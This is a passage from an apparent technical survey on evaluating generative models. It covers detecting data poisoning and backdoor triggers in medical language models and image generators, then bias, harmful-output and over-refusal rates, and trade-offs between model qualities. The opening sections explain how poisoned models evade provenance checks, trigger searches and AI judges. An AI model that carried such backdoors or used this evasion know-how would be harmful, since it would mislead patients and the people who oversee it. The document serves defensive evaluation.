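The poisoned results in the table come from models fine-tuned only on poisoned answers. When Yang and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean answers, the harmful behaviour grew with the poisoned share, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off at around 75%. By contrast, the share hardly mattered for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested. This is probably because a trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas clean answers about vaccines contradict the poisoned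 ones. If that is right, an attacker needs very little data to plant a backdoor but a good deal more to reverse what a model usually says on a common topic. The small rise that Alber and colleagues got from poisoning 0.001% of the data would fit this.

### Checking where the data came from

An evaluator with access to the training data can start with its provenance records, which show where each document came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The check should include the reference set and the held-out examples, since a fault they share with the model won't show up in the model's scores.

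Reading a random sample of documents is unlikely to uncover poisoning. If documents average 1,000 tokens, Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on about 260 million of them, and the 250 poisoned ones made up roughly one in a million. By the formula for triggers, someone who read 50,000 random documents would have about a 5% chance of finding even one. Automatic filters can cover the whole set, but they have to be designed for a particular kind of poison. Gibberish should be easier to find than a fluent article with a false claim about a drug.

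None of these studies measured how often provenance checks catch poisoned data. Such checks would also miss some attacks. Souly and colleagues describe work in which a model learned to give chosen responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data. EvilEdit changes the model after training, so it leaves no trace in the data. For a downloaded model, the evaluator also needs to know who trained it and whether the file is the one they released.

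### Asking about sensitive topics

A few direct questions can reveal a large shift in a model's answers on a topic. The poisoned GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 20.4% of patients, so the chance that it would recommend it for five random patients in a row is about 0.04%. Detecting a smaller shift takes more answers. If poisoning raised the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 14.8%, an evaluator would need more than 700 answers from each of the clean and poisoned models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

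Deciding what a sound model should answer is harder. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8.0% of the patients before any fine-tuning, fewer than the poisoned GPT-4o did, and for 86.6% after fine-tuning on clean answers. The evaluator therefore cannot safely use another model, or an earlier version of the same model, as the standard, and needs answers from medical experts for the same patients.

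If 200 questions on a topic produce no bad answers, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model gives bad answers to fewer than 1.5% of questions of that kind. This bound does not cover other topics, or the same questions with a trigger added.

### Searching for triggers

With access to the model's weights, an evaluator can try to work backwards to the trigger. ELIJAH, a defence for diffusion models, searches for a pattern that pushes the generator towards an unexpected output. Aiken and colleagues adapted it to their own poisoned generators and made 15 attempts on each dataset at each of several settings. They counted an attempt as successful if the pattern it found made the magenta square appear more often than it did anyway:

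| Images | Original setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| German traffic signs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Canadian and American traffic signs | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The method's reliability depends on the dataset, and at the original setting it failed completely on CIFAR-10. It is also less practical than the table suggests. In the experiment, the researchers knew to look for the square. A defender would have to recognise the fault by looking through the 512 images generated with each recovered pattern, and some patterns raised the rate only modestly. ELIJAH also searches one class at a time, so making five attempts on each of the 43 classes of German signs would produce about 110,000 images to inspect. The table covers only poisoned generators, so it doesn't show how often the search would raise a false alarm on a clean one.

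Other defences check a generator's output, and some flag a backdoor when the images are unusually similar. This should work against an attack that always produces the same cat image. Aiken and colleagues did not test these defences on their own attack, arguing that the defences would fail because the attack's outputs vary.

Testers can also search for signs of poisoning in the classifier trained on the generated images. For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change to the input that would make the classifier choose that label, and it flags the classifier if one label needs an abnormally small change. Lu and colleagues ran it on classifiers trained with images from their fine-tuned generators, and it flagged none for either of the two kinds of trigger they tested. They also tried removing the parts of the network that are least active on clean images, but no setting lowered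 the attack success rate while keeping accuracy high.

Searching is harder still for someone who can only send prompts to a language model. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, testing every one-token trigger takes 200,000 prompts, and testing every two-token trigger takes 40 billion. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled the trigger, and the poisoned models mostly behaved normally, so someone who got close to the right phrase would see little sign of it. A search that finds nothing shows only that any trigger was not among the patterns tested, or that the method could not recover it.

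### Checking the outputs

Evaluators can also check a model's answers for errors, whatever their cause, but using another language model as the judge may not work. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the figure probably covers only the malicious answers, nearly all of which GPT-4 accepted. The poisoned models gave plausible medical reasons for their advice, so people without medical training would also find the problem hard to spot.

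Answers that change with the wording of a question may be a sign of poisoning, because a sound model should give much the same advice however the question is phrased. When GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts, the attack success rate fell by an average of 43% for the poisoned GPT-4o and 17% for a poisoned Llama-3.3 70B. But when the researchers included paraphrased questions in the poisoned training data, the effect shrank to 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama, so consistent answers don't rule out poisoning.

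Alber and colleagues compared model output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. This kind of check doesn't depend on the wording or on another model's assessment. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so these figures imply that about 80% of the alarms were correct.

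That last share depends on how common harmful passages are. If half of the passages in such a test were harmful, the check would have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones by mistake. If the same check ran on a model whose output was harmful only 1% of the time, about 96% of its alarms would be false. The check would still be useful for choosing which answers an expert should read, but an alarm alone would be weak evidence of poisoning.

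Checking outputs against a knowledge base can also miss advice that is wrong only for a particular patient. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. Ibuprofen relieves pain, so a check that looks up the drug without the patient's history could accept the recommendation. Any check on outputs is also limited to what the model has produced, so even a perfect fact-checker would miss the poisoning if none of the test prompts contained the trigger.

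## Measuring skewed and harmful output

Training data can be skewed even when nobody has poisoned them. Developers collect most images and text from the web, where some kinds of people appear more often than they do in real life. Wang and colleagues warn about this unintentional sampling bias.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites US labour statistics showing that 22% of surgeons are women. Suppose that women make up only 10% of the surgeons in photographs on the web. A model that learns from those photographs and draws women 10% of the time will exactly match the held-out photographs, which come from the same collection. KL(p‖q) is then zero, and the model also does as well as possible on FID, precision and recall. If the developer adjusts the model to draw 22% women, KL(p‖q) rises to 0.07 bits, which is a worse score. To measure skew, an evaluator needs a target that doesn't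 come from the training collection.

### Measuring skew

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. write neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a surgeon", that don't mention the attribute of interest
2. generate a fixed number of images for each prompt
3. have people or a classifier label the attribute in each image
4. state a target share
5. compare the measured share with the target, using a confidence interval.

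If 85 of 100 images show men, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.85 ± 0.07

or 78% to 92%. Against a target of 50%, the model shows too many men by 35 percentage points, give or take 7. If the occupation's workforce is 62% men and the evaluator uses that as the target, the excess is 23 points, again give or take 7. Chance is an unlikely explanation in either case. But if only 65 of the images had shown men, the interval would run from 56% to 74%. That excludes 50% but includes 62%, so the target would decide whether the evaluator found a skew at all.

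Gupta and Brown applied this procedure to four versions of Stable Diffusion. They chose 20 occupations, wrote five neutral prompts for each, and generated 20 images per prompt with each model. Men appeared in 76.4% of the 8,000 images, and in 57.6% of the images of ten occupations that the researchers classed as historically female, such as nurse and librarian. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), which covers five hospital jobs, reports that Qwen-Image drew mostly men while FLUX.1-dev drew mostly women in most of the roles.

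The confidence interval covers only random variation in the images generated from the prompts used, and different wording can change the result. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a man in 82.1% of images when the prompt named an occupation, but in 65.7% when it described the role instead. Small samples make the effect of wording hard to measure. In Gupta and Brown's study, the standard deviation of the share of men across the five prompts averaged between 9.6 and 13.3 points, depending on the model. With only 20 images per prompt, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points.

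Labelling errors also affect the measured skew. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program trained mainly on real photographs, and one of them checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48. If the program mislabels 4% of men and 4% of women, a measured share of 85% men means a true share of 88%, because more men than women end up with the wrong label. A check of 50 images can't rule out an error rate of 13%, which would put the true share at 97%. If the program mostly mislabels women as men, the measured share of men would instead be too high. The labels also describe only apparent gender, in two categories. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), which reviewed 36 papers, found that most work on gender bias did not consider how models represent non-binary people.

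### Why the target is a value judgement

Evaluators have to choose the target themselves, because measurement can't determine which one is right. Someone who chooses 50% probably thinks that a picture of a job shouldn't suggest that it belongs to one sex, while someone who chooses the workforce share thinks that pictures should reflect the world as it is, including any effects of past discrimination. About 4% of US car mechanics are women, so a model that shows men in 96% of its pictures of mechanics matches the workforce share but misses the 50% target by 46 percentage points.

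The choice of baseline can also change whether a newer model counts as an improvement. Gupta and Brown measured how far each occupation was from an even split between men and women. The average distance was 28.9 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 29.1 for the much newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so there was no progress by that standard. The average shortfall of women relative to the workforce, however, fell from 27.1 points to 20.4. The newer model drew more women in traditionally female jobs, which brought it closer to the labour statistics, but it also drew 98% of pilots as men.

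An evaluator who uses labour statistics as the benchmark must still choose which occupational category to compare against. In the US figures, women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners, 89% of maids and housekeepers, and 46% of the two groups combined. A model that draws 20% of "cleaners" as women therefore falls short by about 9, 69 or 26 percentage points, depending on the category.

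Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, a benchmark for image generators, avoid choosing a target for each occupation by always using equal shares. Their score is the KL divergence from equal shares, divided by its largest possible value:

skew = 1 − H / log n

where H is the entropy of the measured shares and n is the number of groups. It runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 when every image shows the same group. With 85% men the score is 0.39, but it would also be 0.39 with 85% women, so the evaluator should report the shares as well. Equal shares are still a value judgement, and perhaps a stranger one for race, where the target gives each of five broad groups 20%.

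Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.002 for gender on this benchmark, which corresponds to a split of about 53 to 47. In Gupta and Brown's study, 77% of the people the same model generated were men, which would score 0.22. The two studies used different labelling programs, but the prompts are probably the main reason for the difference, since Li and colleagues used neutral descriptions of people and Gupta and Brown used only occupations. A low skew score therefore applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

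### Harmful output and refused requests

To measure harmful output, an evaluator runs a fixed set of prompts and has human raters or a classifier decide which outputs are harmful. The evaluator should also run harmless prompts and count how many the model refuses, because a model that refused everything would have a harmful-output rate of zero.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, did both with image generators. They wrote 1,800 harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a request for a tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, and 1,785 harmful counterparts. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused, or if a majority of three AI judges considered the image harmless:

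| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3 (through its API) | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3 (through ChatGPT) | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Models that respond safely to more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones, but not always. DALL-E 3, accessed through its API, refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and responded safely to more of the harmful ones. On prompts about illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused a larger share of the harmless requests (72.5%) than of the harmful ones (58.4%).

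These refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts labeled harmless that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. A few of the prompts may have been harmful, so some refusals may have been correct. People who checked samples agreed with the "harmless" label more than 92% of the time in every category.

### How classifier errors change the rate

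Let h be the true share of harmful outputs, s the share of harmful outputs that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

measured rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Take a classifier that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 20% of the outputs are harmful, the measured rate is 22%, which is close. If only 1% are harmful, the measured rate is 5.9%, nearly six times the true one. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them:

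h = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

The error rates depend on the kind of harm. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five dedicated safety classifiers on 500 images that are dangerous because of what they make possible, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures, and on 200 harmless images of the same types. The best classifier, Shieldstral, caught 44.0% of the harmful images and flagged none of the harmless ones, so if 20% of a model's images were harmful, the measured rate would be 8.8%. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful images and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so its measured rate would be about 5.5% whether none or all of a model's images were harmful. ImageGuard, which Li and colleagues trained for their own benchmark, caught only 20.4% of the harmful images, although it had done well on their tests for toxic and private content.

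Comparisons between models can still be correct despite errors like these. If s and f are the same for both models, the measured difference is (s − f) times the true one, so the ranking is right as long as s is larger than f. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on several datasets that differed in the share of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. They generated 10,000 images with each version and scored them with four classifiers. For the version trained without any images labelled unsafe, the measured rate of unsafe images ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, depending on the classifier. Yet with all four classifiers, this version had a lower measured rate than the versions trained on about 8 million images of which 1.2% or 5% were unsafe.

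With the main classifier, the measured share of generated images that were unsafe rose from 16.6% when no training images were unsafe to 26.4% when 9.6% were. FID stayed between 27.7 and 28.1 for the models trained on about 8 million images, so an evaluator who looked only at FID would have missed the difference. Filtering the training data helped, but even after the researchers removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged, the model still produced unsafe images 13.6% of the time, perhaps because it could combine harmless elements into harmful pictures.

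The rates also depend heavily on the mix of prompts, so a harmful-output rate means little without a description of them. Nine tenths of the prompts in this test were adversarial. The model trained on 1.2% unsafe images had a rate of 22.8% on adversarial prompts and 0.9% on safe ones, which gave 20.6% overall. If only one prompt in a hundred were adversarial, its overall rate would be about 1.1%.

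### Results from broad benchmarks

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) introduced HEIM, an early attempt to measure many of these properties together, in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. They tested 26 models on 12 aspects, including image quality, bias and toxicity. For each aspect they reported a model's win rate, the chance that it beats another model picked at random. DALL-E 2 had a win rate of 97% for matching the prompt but only 10% for gender bias. A smaller model, minDALL-E, had 15% for matching the prompt and 100% for gender bias.

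A win rate of 100% means only that the other models were more biased. The result for minDALL-E could also be partly due to poor image quality. Lee and colleagues labelled gender with CLIP, and if many of the people in the images were too unclear to classify, near-random labels would have made the output look balanced.

To test for toxicity, Lee and colleagues used prompts that weren't toxic themselves but were likely to lead to inappropriate images. Several models based on Stable Diffusion produced such images more than 10% of the time, while minDALL-E, DALL-E mini and GigaGAN did so less than 1% of the time. These rates depend on what counts as inappropriate. Lee and colleagues included images blacked out by Stable Diffusion's safety filter, whereas Cheng and colleagues count them as refusals, and therefore as safe.

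The later benchmark from Li and colleagues added privacy, with prompts that ask for things such as identity documents or pictures of public figures. These are four of its results:

| Model | Gender skew | Race skew | Safe output, toxicity prompts | Safe output, privacy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.286 | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| SDXL | 0.090 | 0.288 | 82.6% | 67.2% |
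| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.008 | 0.204 | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| Show-o | 0.394 | 0.538 | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Show-o had the worst gender skew of all the models tested but the best privacy result, so one safety measure can't replace the others. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is newer than SDXL but did worse on both toxicity and privacy. Friedrich and colleagues also found that newer models did worse. Across 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. They suggest that more capable models may depict the content of harmful prompts more convincingly, so the rise need not mean that safeguards have weakened.

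The results from Zhu and colleagues fit that explanation. They gave 669 harmful requests to 11 recent image generators, which refused only 2.45% on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, and Wan 2.7 Image the least, at 0.45%. Ranking these two models by refusal rate alone would put them in the wrong order, because GPT Image 2 carried out the requests it accepted much more fully. Three AI judges scored how fully each image carried out the harmful request, from 1 to 5, and 94.6% of GPT Image 2's images scored above 4, compared with 16.6% of Wan 2.7 Image's. Counting refusals, about 90% of the requests to GPT Image 2 and 17% of those to Wan 2.7 Image led to an image scoring above 4.

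### How often researchers report safety

Papers that introduce new generation methods may not include tests like these. In the vision-language audit from *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, one of six works evaluated diversity and none reported safety. Five were about generating images or video, and one was about watermarking.

Six works are too few to show how common this is. If 39% of all such works reported safety, a random sample of six would still have a 5% chance of including none that did. One of the six reported diversity, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The sample also wasn't random. The works were chosen to represent different methods, and the survey describes its audit as a snapshot, not an estimate for the whole field. Other researchers may have tested the same models separately, as the benchmarks above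 do. In a similar audit of seven methods for generating tables of records, two were explicitly evaluated for fairness and none for diversity.

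## Reading trade-offs between the criteria

A model can do better on one criterion and worse on another for two reasons. One of the metrics may be faulty, in which case the apparent loss isn't real and the metric needs to be replaced. Or the goals may conflict, so improving one means giving up some of the other, and someone has to decide what the model is for.

Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, got conflicting rankings of SDXL, probably because of the metric. When they measured precision and recall with Inception features, other text-to-image models beat SDXL on both at once. When they used DreamSim, an encoder whose similarity scores match human judgements well, SDXL had the best realism of the group. They suspect that Inception features penalise SDXL's smooth images, which lack fine detail. The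 encoder may not explain the whole difference, because they also computed the DreamSim scores one prompt at a time instead of pooling all the images.

Sound metrics can also disagree when they measure different things. PerCo, a model that redraws a picture from a compressed code and a caption, had the highest recall in one comparison but the least variety among its images for a single input. This can happen because a model that copies its inputs faithfully covers the real variety well across many different photographs but produces near-identical images when it copies the same photograph repeatedly.

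### Pareto fronts

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto front. Chen measured precision and recall for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 at several levels of guidance, using 500 images per ImageNet class. For class 10, three of the settings gave:

| Guidance | Precision | Recall | On the front? |
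|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.652 | 0.805 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.639 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.814 | 0.251 | No, 2 dominates it |

Someone who cares only about precision and recall has no reason to use guidance 4, since guidance 2 is better on both. Choosing between 1 and 2 is harder because guidance 2 gains 0.24 in precision but loses 0.17 in recall, and the table gives no basis for deciding whether that is a good exchange.

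The front differs from class to class. Across the six classes that Chen tested, guidance 1 and 2 are always on it, guidance 4 is on it for three classes, and guidance 8 for only one. Some of these results are fragile. In class 550, guidance 4 dominates guidance 8 by just 0.002 in precision, a gap that chance could easily produce with 500 images. Adding a criterion can also return a setting to the front. For class 10, this would happen to guidance 4 if it matched the requested class better than guidance 2 did.

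### Fidelity against diversity

At each step, a diffusion model with guidance predicts the noise in an image twice, once with the prompt and once without. It then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At w = 1 the model just follows the prompted prediction, and at w = 4 it moves four times as far from the unprompted one. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, describe the distribution that this formula aims for:

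target(x) ∝ q(x | prompt) × [q(x | prompt) / q(x)]^(w − 1)

Suppose a model draws half cats, a quarter dogs and a quarter birds when it has no prompt. For "a pet in a garden" it draws 50% cats, 40% dogs and 10% birds. The target at different levels of guidance is then:

| w | Cats | Dogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 42% | 54% | 3% |
| 4 | 23% | 76% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 4% | 96% | under 0.01% |

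Dogs come to dominate the outputs, even though cats are the most common answer to the prompt, because guidance favours whatever the prompt makes more probable than usual. Here the prompt raises the share of dogs from 25% to 40% and leaves cats at 50%.

Metzer and colleagues prove that each further gain in alignment with the prompt requires a larger increase in divergence than an equal gain before it. They measure alignment by the average logarithm of the ratio in square brackets, and divergence by the KL divergence of the guided output from the output at w = 1. In the pet example, going from w = 1 to w = 2 raises alignment by 0.127 nats and divergence by 0.058 nats. Going on to w = 4 raises alignment by about the same amount, 0.132 nats, but raises divergence by 0.248 nats, more than four times as much as the first step. With exact noise predictions, no other way of sampling from the same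 model can reach the same alignment with less divergence.

This proof concerns one fixed model, and the penalty in it is distance from that model's ordinary output, not from real data. If the ordinary output is poor, some guidance may bring it closer to real images, and Chen's sweeps suggest that this happens. For DiT-XL/2, FID was lower at guidance 2 than at 1, 4 or 8 in all six classes. ZID's signed value indicated too much spread at guidance 1 and too little at 2, 4 and 8 in every class, so the setting with the best FID had already lost some variety. At guidance 8, one class had a precision of 0.89 but a recall of 0.025.

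SiT-XL/2 changed in the same way. All six classes had too much spread at guidance 1. At guidance 2, five had too little and ZID gave no direction for the sixth. From guidance 4 to 16, all six had too little. In class 10, FID fell from 41 to 22 as guidance increased, then rose through 34 and 43 to 49. But in class 910, FID was still better at guidance 16 (107.2) than at guidance 1 (125.8), so an evaluator comparing only those two settings by FID would have picked the one that had lost most of its variety.

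Raising guidance also reduces variety with text prompts, at a rate that depends on the prompt. With FLUX.2 4B, a recent image generator, Metzer and colleagues found that pictures of corgis in space had settled into one pose on a bicycle by w = 6.25, a recommended setting, while pictures of houses still showed different buildings at w = 13. A single guidance level therefore reduces variety much more for some prompts than for others. Astolfi and colleagues found that prompt matching improved most between guidance of about 1 and 3, and that realism usually stopped improving above 7.5.

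Part of this loss is avoidable. Metzer and colleagues found that the loss under ordinary guidance in DiT-XL/2 exceeded the theoretical minimum at every level they tested. A modified version, Adaptive Projected Guidance, did better on two FLUX.2 models but made little difference on simpler ones. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) changed only how the guidance was spread over the denoising steps. At low to moderate strength, this generally kept more diversity than constant guidance, with broadly similar quality. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that raising guidance from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered recall and the Vendi Score. Choosing the starting noise more carefully raised diversity at every level in that range.

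Sometimes one method is best on both criteria. In a CIFAR-10 comparison of three methods, *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) found that its new method generated the requested class most often and had the highest recall. Newer models don't always improve on both, though. Astolfi and colleagues found that SDXL was better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 at realism (measured by DreamSim) and at following the prompt, but its outputs were less diverse.

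### Preference against diversity

Developers often train a model further to raise a reward, such as a score from a program that predicts what people will like. Like generative perplexity, the reward usually scores one output at a time, so a model can do well by producing similar outputs repeatedly.

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, measured this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward was GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, and the diversity score was the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt. These are their results, averaged over three training runs for each tuned model:

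| Model | GenEval | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.63 | 0.302 |
| Tuned with the usual penalty | 0.96 | 0.174 |
| Usual penalty plus an MMD reward | 0.96 | 0.196 |
| Usual penalty plus a DreamSim reward | 0.96 | 0.225 |

The usual penalty keeps each sampling step close to the original model's, while the added rewards score a whole group of images. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) version rewards images that differ from the rest of the group but resemble the original model's output. It recovered 17% of the lost diversity and the DreamSim version recovered 40%, but neither came near the original level. The DreamSim version was trained on a measure closely related to the one in the last column, so the 17% is probably the fairer figure.

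Poor tuning can make the conflict between criteria look worse than it is. When Passaro and colleagues trained the model to draw legible text, a weak penalty and a strong one both reached a reward of 0.96, but diversity was 0.128 with the weak penalty and 0.192 with the strong one. The strong penalty dominates on these two criteria, although training took about twice as long.

Language models lose diversity too, but preference training isn't always the main cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The average distance fell from 0.32 in the raw model to 0.12 in the version trained to reason and 0.11 in the ordinary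 assistant.

The two versions ended up about equally narrow, but they lost their variety at different points in training. The reasoning version lost 62% in the first stage, when it learned to imitate answers from two other models, and only 4 percentage points more in preference training, when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The ordinary assistant, which had more varied examples to imitate, lost 38% in the first stage and another 23 points in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matter as well as the method.

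The conflict is sharpest for stories. The raw model's 16 stories had a Vendi Score of 6.9 and the tuned models' had about 2.6, yet a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. Measuring only how much the wording varied would have hidden this loss of diversity. For the reasoning version, that measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on this task while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, because the model was telling much the same story in different words.

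Models that skipped imitation and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the raw model's variety on average. However, they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning version. None of these models beats the others on both variety and accuracy.

Narrowing is not inevitable, and it can be an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, a language model's answers can be more varied than the target's. The evaluator therefore needs to know how varied the real answers are before treating a fall in diversity as a loss.

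### Privacy against fidelity

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Developers usually achieve it by limiting how much each example can influence a training step and then adding random noise.

Hassanzadeh and Tillman (2022), in *Generative Models with Information-Theoretic Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks*, measured the cost with small GANs trained on 7,000 pictures of clothing. Their attacker tried to pick out the training pictures by how confident the discriminator was that each one was real, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. They tuned the models until the attack succeeded about equally often:

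| Model | Attack accuracy | FID | Accuracy of a classifier trained on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private GAN | 16.9% | 46.1 | 76.1% |
| Their own method, PIGAN | 17.7% | 22.8 | 81.7% |

PIGAN trains on separate parts of the data and penalises the generator if a classifier can tell which part its output reflects. Strengthening that penalty cut the attack's accuracy from 28.8% to 17.7% and raised FID only from 20.7 to 22.8, so a model can resist this attack with an FID well below 46. But the comparison is unfair to differential privacy, which limits every possible attack, while PIGAN has no formal guarantee and might fail against a new one. On CIFAR-10 the two FIDs were 75.4 and 70.4, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

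Average scores don't show which groups a private model represents worst, but the definition of differential privacy suggests that they are the small ones. If removing one record changes a probability by at most a factor of e^ε, removing ten changes it by at most e^(10ε). Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and ε is 0.1. A model trained without those ten might generate a patient with the disease once in a million records. Under the strict form of the guarantee, a model trained with them can do so at most 2.7 times in a million, although the real rate is 1,000 in a million. For a condition that 1,000 patients share, the factor is e^100, which is no limit in practice.

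A better network cannot loosen this bound, because it follows from the guarantee itself, but more data can. With ten times as many patients and the same ε, 100 of them have the disease and the factor rises to about 22,000. Weakening the guarantee to ε = 1 would give the same factor with the original ten patients. More data can also improve privacy and fidelity together without any guarantee, since Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delay copying.

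### Safety against diversity

A filter that removes harmful material also removes some harmless material, possibly more from some groups than from others. Suppose half the people in a training set are women, and a filter for sexual images wrongly discards 20% of the harmless pictures of women but 5% of those of men. The women's share falls to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or 46%. If the developer applies the same filter to the model's output, the share falls further, to 41%. Every remaining picture may be safe and realistic, so a test for harmful content would not detect the change.

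Filtering outputs can also reduce the variety of images for a single prompt. Astolfi and colleagues generated several images for each prompt and kept only those that matched it best. For all their models, this improved prompt matching and realism but lowered diversity, though less than guidance did. They filtered for relevance, but a safety filter could have a similar effect if it favours the most conventional pictures.

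They also found that the choice of model and setting affects how well different regions are represented. They compared generated images of everyday objects in six regions, such as a chair in Africa, with real photographs. Africa and West Asia had the worst combinations of realism and diversity, and regional differences grew as the settings favoured realism over diversity. But SDXL narrowed the gap between Africa and both Europe and the Americas in diversity and in showing the requested object, so better models can also help.

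Protecting diversity doesn't guarantee fair representation. Passaro and colleagues warn that pulling a tuned model back towards the original preserves the original's biases along with its variety.

The evidence is mixed on whether making a model safer must reduce its variety or usefulness. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, safer systems tended to refuse more harmless prompts, but DALL-E 3's API Pareto-dominated both Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro. When Friedrich and colleagues filtered unsafe images out of the training data, unsafe output fell while FID hardly changed. A small change in which groups of people appear in the images would probably not show up in FID, so the evaluator should count those groups before and after filtering.

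### Testing for a real conflict

The evaluator can first compare two sets of real photographs to see how high precision and recall can both be on that metric. If a model scores lower on either, the cause is the model, not a necessary trade-off between the two. If the real photographs also score badly, the metric or the sample size is at fault. Repeating the sweep with a second encoder, as in the SDXL case, is a further check.

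Comparing two models at their default settings can't show whether one is better overall or just reflects a different trade-off. Passaro and colleagues therefore compared models at the same reward. For each training run, they took the first saved version that reached the target, and they counted a method as successful only if all three runs reached it. They also tried several strengths of the usual penalty to trace a curve of possible results for the standard method. The new rewards gave results beyond the end of that curve, with more diversity, less drift from the original model, or both. An evaluator who picks the best of many settings should test those settings again on fresh samples, because some will have scored well by luck.

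For tasks with right answers, Karouzos and colleagues offer a more direct test. A model that stops making mistakes will become less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong, and nobody would want that variety back. They therefore measured diversity twice, once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones:

share of real narrowing = fall in diversity among correct answers / fall in diversity among all answers

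If diversity falls by 0.20 overall and by 0.05 among correct answers, a quarter of the loss is real narrowing. This share of the loss was 83% for following detailed instructions, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. The figures are approximate because it is mainly on easier questions that a weaker model gets enough correct answers to compare.

The lost variety can reduce the benefit of sampling several answers, even where accuracy is high. On the school maths problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the raw model's accuracy by 24 percentage points. It raised the reasoning version's accuracy by only 0.4 points, partly because that model was already right 93% of the time and partly because its 16 answers were nearly identical. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less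 accurate.

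## Combining the results into one judgement

An evaluator who has run all these tests has many scores but usually has to choose one model. The obvious method is a weighted average. Suppose three image generators have the scores below, from 0 to 1, where safety is the share of risky prompts that the model handles safely. The last three columns give the averages under different weights for fidelity, diversity and safety, in that order:

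| Model | Fidelity | Diversity | Safety | Equal weights | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.750 | **0.810** | 0.755 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | **0.767** | 0.740 | 0.720 |
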